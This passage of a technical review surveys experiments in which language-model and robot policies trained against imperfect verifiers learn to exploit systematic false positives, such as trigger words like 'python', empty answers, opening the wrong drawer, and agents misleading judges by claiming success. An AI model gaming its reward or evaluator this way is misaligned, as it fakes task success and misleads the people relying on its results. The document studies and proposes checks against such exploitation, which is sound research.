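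The collapse also shows a limit of the reweighting formula in the previous section. These verifiers gave every correct answer the maximum reward, so exact reweighting would never reduce the share of correct answers. In Qwen's "python" run, that share fell from about 20% to 0.6%. The formula does not account for the fact that training a neural network on one answer also changes its answers to other problems. Writing "python" works on every problem, whereas each sum has a different correct answer, so the model probably learned to write "python" faster than it learned the arithmetic, and lost correct behaviour in the process.

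Models also exploit a trigger less when it works less consistently. When the verifier accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error, and their training looked almost normal. Correct answers earned the full reward every time, so their average reward was higher than that of wrong "python" answers. A detector that always accepts one kind of failure is therefore more dangerous than one that accepts it half the time, even if that kind of failure is rare in the test set.

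Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, its false-positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the error only delayed training. The model hit the range more easily when it was wider or closer to the lengths the model already tended to produce.

An error that ruins one policy can also be harmless to another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the planted error had no effect. But the verifier that accepted approximate answers now caused collapse at most settings instead of a plateau. The main patterns held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. Still, exploitability depends on both the detector and the policy, so testing the detector alone can't establish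 it.

### Errors that come with real verifiers

The errors in these experiments were planted, and real ones can be systematic without being very harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a common set of programming tasks whose original tests, about three per task, let some wrong programs pass every time. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with about 105 generated tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

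The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the models trained with them did only 0.2 points worse on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Zhang audited the false positives and found that about half were definitely wrong code, so the loss was small even though many of the errors were real. The share of false positives was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and didn't grow. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually useless on the next task, which may be why these errors didn't spread as "python" did. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models or longer training could give a different result.

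A wrong answer key produces a similarly local error, because the verifier accepts one wrong answer to one question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that a wrong label reinforces a mistake only if the policy can produce a matching answer. Otherwise the question is wasted. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore used the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more of the key, and no level of noise was safe. But according to Gupta and Joshi, replacing every label lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of only 9.8 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer and found little loss in most settings with up to 30% of the key replaced.

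Triggers that work on every question do more damage. One example is the fine-tuned verifier, described earlier, that accepted a single opening brace. Gupta and Joshi list others. One language-model judge tended to accept phrases that open a chain of reasoning, and 94% of the outputs of a policy trained against it became "Thought Process:". Training against another judge collapsed in five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. The other five runs used the same judge and did not collapse, so a single successful run is weak evidence that a detector is safe.

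### From text to cameras

In the text experiments, researchers changed the pattern of a verifier's errors and the outcome changed, which shows that the pattern can matter more than the error rate. The experiments don't show how often a camera-based detector has an exploitable pattern, or how quickly a robot would find it. The evidence is narrow even for text, since 44 of the 46 policy-training studies that Gupta and Joshi count use a Qwen model.

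Exploiting detector errors could be harder for robots than for language models. Each of Egashira and colleagues' runs used 128,000 answers, whereas the WidowX runs described earlier lasted as few as 86 attempts, so a robot has far fewer chances to find a rare trigger. A robot also has to move objects to produce a trigger, while a language model only has to choose a word. Small changes in position or lighting might change the detector's verdict, which would make the error less consistent. But RoboReward gave 45 wrong success verdicts out of 51 on the bowl task, so visual false positives can still dominate a short training run.

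The visual feature that triggers a detector error is also often the failure itself. A model can write "Certainly" and still get the sum right, but a robot that opens only the upper drawer has failed. If the policy succeeds 20% of the time, every success has a true advantage of +2 and every failure −0.5, so wrong-object failures have a conditional advantage of −0.5. The arithmetic results would suggest that these failures either decline or come to dominate. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, wrong-object failures and successes both increased, so the categories from text don't fully apply to a robot with a graded reward.

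*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) offers some evidence from visual rewards that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives do. The researchers trained simulated agents to follow instructions, using rewards from a VLM. The VLM turns the images and the instruction into vectors, and the reward is their cosine similarity, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. This reward was prone to false positives, and agents trained with VLM rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The researchers proposed a binary reward that gives credit more sparingly, and it improved learning.

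The closest robot test comparing systematic with random detector errors comes from Guan and colleagues. A simulated arm tried to stack one cube on another or put a cube in a tray, and a VLM judged a picture of the result. After each round of 100 attempts, they refitted a scripted controller's settings to the attempts the VLM accepted. In a parallel run, they first shuffled the verdicts among the true successes and, separately, among the true failures. For example, if the VLM accepted 10 of 40 failures, the shuffled run accepted 10 of the 40 at random. Shuffling kept the numbers of true and false acceptances in that round the same but removed any link between the verdict and the kind of failure.

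The table shows the share of final attempts that ended in the failures Guan and colleagues chose to track in each setting. They tracked mostly failures that the VLM was known to accept. Differences are in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| VLM | Task and camera | Real verdicts | Shuffled verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, low front | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
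| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, oblique | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, oblique | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, oblique | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Stack, low front | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Tray, oblique | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Tray, low front | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |
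| Qwen3.8-27B | Stack, low front | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |

In the setting with the largest difference, the tracked failure was leaving the cube on the table behind the tray. The VLM had accepted all 17 examples of this failure in an earlier test from the same camera. The success rate in this setting was also lower with real verdicts (75.8%) than with shuffled ones (92.8%). Half of the settings showed no clear difference, so a detector error that depends on the kind of failure doesn't always affect what the policy learns.

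The five runs behind the 15.4% average also differed widely. In 100 final attempts each, they produced 15, 0, 10, 31 and 21 of these failures with real verdicts, and 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0 with shuffled ones. One run with real verdicts therefore never picked up the mistake, although it used the same VLM and camera as the others.

Most of the harm came from failures that training didn't remove. In an earlier version of the experiment, Guan and colleagues compared the initial and final policies in seven settings where the VLM had a known weakness. The tracked failures became rarer in six of them, though usually by less than when ground truth was used to select the attempts. They became more common only in the setting with the same tray and camera as above, where they rose by 7.8 points.

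The shuffle matches the numbers of acceptances only within its own rounds. Once the two runs have selected different attempts, their policies differ, and their later error rates and the amount of data they keep may differ too. The comparison shows that assigning false positives to particular failures changed the result in some settings, but it can't isolate that effect at a constant error rate. The controller also had only a few adjustable settings, so it couldn't find a new way to fool the camera, although a neural network policy might.

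## What happens when a robot policy is trained against a visual reward model?

When Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot on a visual reward model, it got better at opening the requested drawer but also opened the wrong drawer more often. Training on the true outcome raised success at least as much without the extra mistakes. Their October 2026 experiment included both a matching set of runs rewarded by the true outcome and a simulator label for every failure, which the earlier robot studies did not combine.

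### The drawer experiment

As described at the start, the robot must open a closed middle drawer while an upper drawer is already ajar. It runs a diffusion policy, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. The policy receives images from two cameras and generates 75 of these sequences per attempt.

The starting policy had learned only by imitation, most recently from 167 drawer demonstrations. The researchers gave it eight attempts at each of twelve layouts and, among the layouts with two to six successes, chose the one with the most. This rule avoids tasks that are nearly hopeless or nearly solved, and it doesn't take wrong-drawer failures into account. Over 512 attempts at the chosen layout, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and had a wrong-object failure 14.1% of the time.

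They then fine-tuned the policy with PPO for 40 iterations of 126 attempts each (5,040 in total), giving one reward at the end of each attempt. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task was done, based on eight frames from a separate camera. In the control runs, it was the middle drawer's final opening as a fraction of the required 54 mm, capped at 1. This "completion" reward gives partial credit, unlike a plain success label, but the upper drawer has no effect on it.

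Both groups had the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts. The researchers always evaluated the policy from iteration 40, so they could not pick the checkpoint with the best results. They used the same 512 random seeds for every policy.

### Success and wrong-object failures rose together

The table gives changes from the starting policy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The last column includes every attempt that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, even if it also opened the middle drawer.

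| Reward in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 | +15.7 ± 3.8 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 | +14.7 ± 4.0 |
| Robometer's own recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 | +15.0 ± 4.0 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 | +5.0 ± 4.6 |

After Robometer training, the policy succeeded in about 27% of attempts and made the wrong-object mistake in 25%. After completion training, it succeeded in 31% and made that mistake in 16%.

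Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine with three more runs per reward. Wrong-object failures rose by at least 7.4 points in all eight Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the eight completion runs. If the choice of reward made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely in about 2 of 10,000 experiments. Across all sixteen runs, Robometer training produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than completion training (± 3.3) and a success rate 4.5 points lower (± 3.3).

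This is nearly a measurement of exploitability, but the researchers counted wrong-object failures regardless of the score Robometer gave them, so 8.3 points isn't exactly the increase in failures that Robometer would accept.

Stronger optimization doesn't explain the gap, because the two groups of policies ended almost equally far from the starting policy, at 2.46 nats per decision for the Robometer policies and 2.33 for the completion policies. The 20 mm cutoff for a wrong-object failure doesn't explain it either. The gap in the first five runs per reward stayed between about 8 and 11 points at every cutoff the researchers tried, from 5 to 50 mm.

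In the control, completion training made the robot open the upper drawer somewhat more often, usually while succeeding at the task (last column of the table). Even a reward based on ground truth does not discourage side effects that it leaves out.

### A second reward model and Robometer's own recipe

After training with RoboReward-8B as the reward model, the policy had slightly more wrong-object failures (26%) than successes (23%). Lee and colleagues used the same reward model to train a real arm to open a drawer.

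Robometer's developers recommend a more complex reward than the one used in the main runs. The robot loses one point at every step and regains up to one point for predicted progress, and the attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues checked this success test on 4,464 drawer attempts from a related set of experiments. It accepted 73% of successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 1.6% of other failures. At these rates, about 41% of the attempts it accepted had failed, although an untrained policy would produce a different mix of attempts.

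The test also triggered earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Stopping early avoids the remaining per-step penalties, so this recipe can give a higher reward for opening the wrong drawer than the right one. In the training runs, the researchers calculated the reward as if the attempt had stopped but let the simulation continue, so they did not reproduce the recipe exactly.

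Robometer's 18 success verdicts on Liang and colleagues' bowl task were all correct, so a success test that works on one task can be unreliable on another. Liang and colleagues even trained Robometer to predict zero progress for videos paired with the instruction for a different task.

To find out what Robometer had learned from this, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 drawer attempts with altered instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while the wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer and so now matched the instruction, averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task but did not reliably reflect which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same problem. A video from a different task usually shows different objects or a different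 scene, so a model can learn to reject it without learning to tell two drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene.

### A policy with a history of learned rewards

A repeat of the experiment used a second drawer layout and a policy that had already trained on rewards from RoboReward-8B and on data weighted by Robometer's scores. The policy began with 23.0% successes and 16.6% wrong-object failures. Five Robometer runs raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 (± 3.0). Three runs with a completion reward raised success by 13.3 points and changed wrong-object failures by −1.6 (± 2.9).

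The effect is smaller here, and in two of the five Robometer runs the increase could be chance. But because the seeds are shared, we can trace which outcomes the new ones replaced. Across the five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in some other way became successes, and another 189 became wrong-object failures (the wrong drawer). Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures therefore mainly replaced other failures, as the reweighting formula predicts when successes and wrong-object failures both score well above average.

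### On a physical robot

The researchers rebuilt the scene at full size around a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the simulation-trained policies on it without further training. They tested three Robometer policies and three completion policies, 40 times each. Every round included one trial each of the starting policy, a Robometer policy and a completion policy, in random order, so that any gradual change in the setup would affect all three alike.

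| Policy | Trials | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 120 | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After Robometer training | 120 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After completion training | 120 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training produced a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 percentage points higher than completion training did (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). Luo and colleagues had chosen this comparison as their main result before the first trial. Each Robometer policy failed this way in 9 to 11 of 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 of 40 for each completion policy.

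The evidence that success rose is weaker. The Robometer policies succeeded 6.7 percentage points more often than the starting policy, but the margin of error is 9.2 points, so the hardware trials don't establish that both outcomes rose.

All the training used simulated images, so the trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real arm, but they don't show what training on real video would do. Robometer seems to make the same error on real footage. On videos of the starting policy, its average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.01 for other failures, though the first two averages come from only 10 and 13 videos.

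### Why the usual checks look fine

A team with only the simulated Robometer runs would find, before training, that Robometer separates this policy's successes from its failures with an AUROC of 0.85. During training, the team would see the success rate rise from 17% to 27% and Robometer's average score rise with it. Robometer's score doesn't help diagnose the problem, since it also rose in the completion runs, though by less.

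The team's overall failure rate would fall from 83% to 73%, but wrong-object failures would double from 17% to 34% of all failures. A team that only counts successes would not notice the doubling or know that completion training could have given a higher success rate.

Watching a few videos might not help much. Someone who watched 20 attempts before training and 20 after would expect to see about three wrong-object failures in the first batch and five in the second. They would notice the difference only if they counted this mistake separately, and even then they could easily attribute it to chance.

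### Runs in which success fell

In another set of experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the policy network fixed. The movements of a diffusion policy depend on the noise it starts from, so they prepared 24 fixed noise sequences and trained only a small selector to choose among them. Adding up their five drawer runs with Robometer as the reward, and the matching completion runs, gives these counts out of 224 attempts:

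| Outcome | Before training | After Robometer | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 43 (19%) | 15 (7%) | 173 (77%) |
| Wrong-object failure | 41 (18%) | 187 (83%) | 10 (4%) |

Wrong-object failures rose sharply in all five runs, and the fall in success was statistically clear in three. Robometer's average score roughly doubled. A team that tracked true success would have caught the problem quickly.

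The completion column shows that the 24 sequences included good choices. The selectors trained on Robometer had moved about 2.07 nats from choosing evenly among all 24, which is about as concentrated as choosing evenly among three. Robometer gave its highest scores to sequences that open the upper drawer, so selectors this concentrated ended up choosing those. Fine-tuning the whole network for 40 iterations did not move the policy that far.

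A weaker reward model did not cause the same problem. LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction, did not increase wrong-object failures in any of its six drawer runs, but it didn't clearly improve success in any of them either. The policy seems to have learned too little from LIV's reward to pick up the wrong behavior.

### How far the result reaches

The full training method was tested on two simulated tasks, drawers and stacking cubes, with one to eight runs per reward, and only the drawer task was also run on a real robot. The drawer scene also makes it easy to open the wrong drawer, because a second one stands ajar near the first. The starting policy already did so in one attempt out of seven. There may be no comparable mistake to make on a kitchen table with one object on it. The intervals cover variation between training runs and between attempts,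 but not between tasks, robots or laboratories.

The training runs were also short, and at most about a third of attempts succeeded by the end. In the second layout, the average increase in wrong-object failures grew at every checkpoint, from 0.7 points after ten iterations to 3.8 after forty. Longer training might have continued this rise. It might also have reversed it, since the reweighting formula implies that wrong-object failures stop becoming more common once the policy's average score exceeds theirs.

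These limits leave more doubt about how common the problem is than about whether it exists, because the separation between the two groups of drawer runs is hard to explain otherwise. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, cites the result without disputing it. It adds that nobody has systematically measured the same effect in agents that search for a robot program that a judge will accept.

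The survey describes one case, from a benchmark called SEAR, in which an agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. The detector then accepted 699 later attempts, 91% of which had failed. Each acceptance ended the attempt, and the agent stored it in memory as a fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The case involved no gradient-based training, and with only three runs, the false memories may not explain the whole difference.

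### Robots that learn from scratch

Unlike the drawer policy, which could already do its task some of the time, the policies in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) started out random. They were trained on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, and their only reward was a VLM's estimate of progress. When the paper's own model, SOLE-R1, provided that estimate, the robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini.

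The researchers compared the progress that each model reported with the trained policy's true progress. When GPT-5 or Gemini provided the reward, failed policies usually had high reported progress but almost no true success. With SOLE-R1, most failures occurred because the model's scores were correctly low but too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

They also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. In 42% of GPT-5's cases, 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 9% of SOLE-R1's, the reward model reported success when the images showed otherwise, for instance by treating a hidden object as lifted or a gripper near an object as grasping it. When they removed genuine failed attempts from SOLE-R1's training data, policies exploited the resulting model much more often.

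Schroeder and colleagues defined the categories and also developed one of the models in the comparison. They report no runs trained on ground-truth rewards, so it isn't clear how many of the 40 tasks the robot could have learned with a perfect reward. Even without that control, a high reported score alongside near-zero success is good evidence of exploitation. This kind of exploitation is also much easier to notice than what happened with the drawer, since anyone who measured true success would see that the robot hadn't learned the task.

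### Agents that use a computer

Training on a VLM's verdicts can also work fairly well. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained UI-TARS, an agent that operates a desktop by clicking and typing. A small VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B, looked at the final screenshot and the instruction and returned a yes or no as the reward. They then measured true success on three separate benchmarks. These are the results with one model per operating system:

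| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

Raw verdicts raised true success on all three. (The paper's conclusion reports a slight drop on OSWorld, but its results table shows a gain of 13.5 points.) The judge's published error counts imply that it accepted about 48% of successes and 25% of failures on Linux tasks, a Youden's index of only 0.23. An agent can still learn from a judge this inaccurate if the judge doesn't reliably accept any particular kind of failure.

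The corrected verdicts use the backward correction described earlier, which only shifts and rescales the rewards within one operating system. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in principle, such a change shouldn't affect policy-gradient methods. The extra gain may therefore come from the new reward scale working better with the training algorithm, or from chance, since the results table gives one figure per setting and no intervals. They also don't report how many of the trained agent's failures the judge accepted, so false positives could have increased alongside success, as they did in the drawer experiment.

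Unlike a robot arm, a computer-use agent writes text as it works, and that text can mislead a judge. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-use agents, finds that their main error is accepting incomplete tasks, and that their verdicts depend more on the agent's written history than on the screen. An agent could learn to exploit this by claiming success without doing the task. For this reason, *ZeroGUI* (2025), an earlier project that trained agents on VLM verdicts, withheld the agent's messages from the judge.

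A screenshot can still fail to show whether a task succeeded. If the task is to export a presentation as an image file, the program's window may look the same whether or not the file exists. *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge that can open files, read settings and run commands after the agent has finished. The judge agreed with ground-truth scripts on 86.9% of 321 attempts. An agent trained on its rewards reached 34.0% on OSWorld, and the researchers describe the training signal as comparable to the scripts'.

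## Can exploitation be predicted before training?

Researchers can sometimes predict which failures a policy will learn to exploit, as long as the initial policy already produces them. Luo and colleagues scored one batch of rollouts from the initial policy and correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies. Guan and colleagues instead measured a VLM's errors on staged examples of each type of failure. They used those errors to forecast which failures the VLM would accept during training, but the forecast did worse than assuming that the VLM accepts every type equally often.

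### A check on one batch of rollouts

Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the rollouts it can replace, as the reweighting formula implies. Both averages describe the initial policy, so a laboratory can calculate them before any training. Luo and colleagues turned this into a four-step check:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
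2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score each rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

The check took between 120 and 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The simulator provides the labels in simulation, but on a physical robot a person has to watch the videos, which is manageable for a single batch. On the hardware videos of the starting policy, Robometer's average for wrong-object failures was far above its average of 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have flagged it on real video too.

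In the drawer scene, training can turn any kind of rollout into a wrong-object failure, so the scores of wrong-object failures should be compared with the average score of all rollouts. By that comparison, Robometer's scores for the first drawer policy, given earlier, are a clear warning of exploitation. A laboratory that checked only whether successes outscore wrong-object failures would have found that they do, narrowly, and might have gone ahead with training.

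Because the check compares averages, it is exact only for weak optimization. A laboratory that plans to optimize strongly should also look at which outcomes are overrepresented among the top-scoring rollouts, since Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n selection amplifies those outcomes.

### Which rollouts compete

The stacking task shows why the comparison in the last step matters. The instruction is to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The decoy is either blue or a slightly different red. In a wrong-object failure, the decoy ends up on the block instead of the bright red cube.

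The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first of two positions, and 78% did after the researchers swapped the cubes. If such a policy learns to favour one position, it stacks less often from the other, so a decoy stack mainly replaces a target stack. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of decoy stacks with those of target stacks, not with those of all rollouts.

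Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had stacked. With the near-red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the check flagged Robometer. With the cubes swapped, target stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52, so the check did not flag it.

The third placement kept the target in the first position but trained with both decoy colours. Robometer scored blue stacks at only 0.17, which lowered the average for decoy stacks to about 0.45, below the 0.67 for target stacks. Based on the near-red rollouts alone, the researchers would still have predicted more decoy stacks. But the policy makes one choice of position for both colours, so they used the pooled average and predicted that training would favour target stacks.

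All three predictions were fixed before training, and all were right. In the flagged placement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts over three Robometer runs. In the other two placements, they fell from 18% to zero, and success rates reached 88% and 84%. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in all three placements.

The result also depended on what the decoy stacks were compared with. More than half of the initial attempts stacked nothing and scored low, so the average over all rollouts was only 0.30 to 0.34. Decoy stacks beat that average in every placement, so comparing them with all rollouts would have flagged all three placements, two of them wrongly. A laboratory therefore has to know which behaviours its policy chooses between. Luo and colleagues found out by swapping two cubes, but finding out could be much harder for a policy that handles many objects and instructions.

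This table lists the seven studies that used an unmodified reward model. The comparison score is the average over all rollouts for the drawer and over target stacks for stacking.

| Study | Reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Flagged? | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, first policy | Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, first policy | RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
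| Drawer, first policy | Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second policy | Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy second | Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy first | Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, both decoy colours | Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

### Putting the other drawer back

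If wrong-object failures increase because Robometer rewards movement of the wrong object, hiding that movement from Robometer should stop the increase. Luo and colleagues tested this with a re-rendered reward. After each rollout, they restored the simulator's state for each of the eight frames that Robometer scores. They moved every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position and left the robot and the named objects where they were. They then re-rendered the frames and scored them with the same Robometer.

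On the first drawer policy's rollouts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The scores of successes barely changed. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, the score for decoy stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. The check no longer flagged either task. The researchers again recorded the predictions before training.

Both predictions held. In stacking, three runs ended with no decoy stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 (± 3.7), almost exactly as with the true completion reward. On the physical robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. The new policies' trials took place later, not in the same random rounds as the others, so a change in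 the setup could have contributed to the difference.

To test whether rendering the frames a second time was enough to cause the improvement, the researchers rendered and scored them again without moving anything back. Three stacking runs then ended with 91, 88 and 47 decoy stacks in 128 attempts, up from 26, and a drawer run reproduced the original rise. This is good evidence that the growth came from the score for moving the wrong object.

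Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut successful drawer attempts from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of its 88 successes, the initial policy had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, so the rule would have given those attempts no reward.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore its state. It also removes evidence of side effects, so a robot that pulled out the upper drawer on the way to opening the middle one would get the same reward as one that left the upper drawer alone.

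### How much the nine predictions prove

Counting the two re-rendered studies, the check was right in all nine studies. The learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than ground truth did in the five studies the check flagged, and the learned reward produced no more in the other four. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training, but they had already run the other two studies, which used plain Robometer on the drawer task.

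The nine studies are not independent tests, because they cover only two simulated tasks and four start from the same drawer policy. The check also predicts only the direction of a change, not its size. Of the two drawer policies trained on plain Robometer, the second had a larger gap between wrong-object failures and the average rollout (0.36 against 0.29) but a smaller excess of wrong-object failures over ground-truth training (5.3 points against 9.2).

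The researchers also estimated how much failure and success rates would change by reweighting the 512 initial drawer rollouts. These were not advance predictions, because they had to set the strength of optimization from the reward gain that training eventually reached. For Robometer on the first drawer policy, the estimated rise in wrong-object failures was 7.2 points, and the measured rise was 10.2. For a small success classifier that they had trained on simulator labels, the estimated rise in success was 33 points, about twice the measured 16.

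The check can also be compared with AUROC. For the runs that only chose between 24 fixed noise sequences, Luo and colleagues calculated how far wrong-object failures scored above the average rollout. This gap had a correlation of 0.80 with the later rise in wrong-object failures, while the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of 0.10. But these figures cover only five drawer runs, and if they are rank correlations, chance would produce 0.80 or more about one time in 15. The stacking experiment is stronger evidence for the check, because the researchers changed only the position of the cubes and the outcome reversed as predicted.

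### A map of errors with a gap at the rim

Guan and colleagues tried to predict which specific types of failure a VLM would accept while a policy trained on its verdicts. They staged 348 final scenes in simulation, showing either a success (a cube stacked or put in a tray) or a failure (a cube dropped behind the goal, left on the edge or still in the gripper). For each failure type and each of four camera views, they recorded how often the VLM classified the scene as a success.

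They then ran the training loop described earlier, in which a controller refits its settings to the attempts that the VLM accepts, for eight combinations of VLM, task and camera. To forecast the mix of accepted failures, they multiplied the actual number of failures of each type during training by the map's acceptance rate for that type. They therefore only had to predict the VLM's errors.

To pass a test set before data collection, the forecast had to correlate with the observed mix at 0.5 or more and come closer to it, measured by KL divergence, than two simpler forecasts. The correlation was 0.82, but the forecast failed because its average divergence was 0.383, compared with 0.342 for a simpler forecast that assumed the same acceptance rate for every failure type.

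The prediction was most wrong for Qwen3.8-27B judging the tray task through the low front camera. In this setting, the model had accepted no failures on the staged scenes used for the map, and the researchers had labelled it as having no blind spot. During training, hovers (cubes still held above the tray floor) made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

The staged hovers had all been too high for the tray to hide the gap under the cube. The tray's rim is 20 mm above its floor, and the bottom of the cube hung about 26 or 46 mm above the floor. The policy also produced hovers below the rim, where the tray's front wall can hide the gap. To test whether this affected the VLM's judgments, Guan and colleagues staged hovers above and below the rim in the same 40 scenes. The VLM accepted 0 of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

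The result depended on the camera. The VLM accepted none of the 160 low hovers from directly above, 16 from the side, and all 160 from the oblique camera. It also accepted 85 of the high hovers from the oblique camera. The weakness was therefore mostly in the oblique view, but it isn't clear from these numbers which visual cue the VLM relied on.

### Fewer failures that are harder to catch

Guan and colleagues used this same setting for the coverage-shift experiment described at the start, in which the VLM's verdicts had no influence on training. Each round, the controller made 100 attempts, kept the ones that the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted its settings to them. A second group sampled from the initial settings throughout without learning. A third refitted the settings to all attempts, good and bad, to separate the effect of refitting from the effect of selecting successes.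 The figures are averages over 20 runs per group:

| | No training | Refitting only | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers below the rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |
| False-positive rate on hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers per attempt | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Training on true successes raised the false-positive rate on the remaining hovers by 18.9 points (95% interval 9.7 to 28.1), even though accepted hovers became rarer. The policy never received the VLM's verdicts, so it can't have exploited the VLM, and the increase came from coverage shift alone. A rising false-positive rate during training therefore isn't enough to show that a policy has learned to fool its detector.

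The counts support this explanation. Without training, the VLM accepted 431 of 499 hovers below the rim (86%) and 66 of 1,093 at or above it (6%). Those two rates hardly changed for the trained policy, which produced 91 hovers below the rim and 84 at or above it. Applying the old rates to the new mix gives an overall false-positive rate of about 48%, close to the 49% observed with all runs pooled, so nearly all of the rise comes from the larger share of low hovers.

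In the refitting-only group, the false-positive rate rose by 10.3 points even though nothing was selected. Selecting true successes added another 8.6 points (1.4 to 15.8). One reason refitting raised the rate is that the initial settings spread the release height evenly between 4 and 50 mm, while the refitted ones follow a log-normal curve, which puts more weight on low heights. The researchers calculated that an ideal refit would raise the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%.

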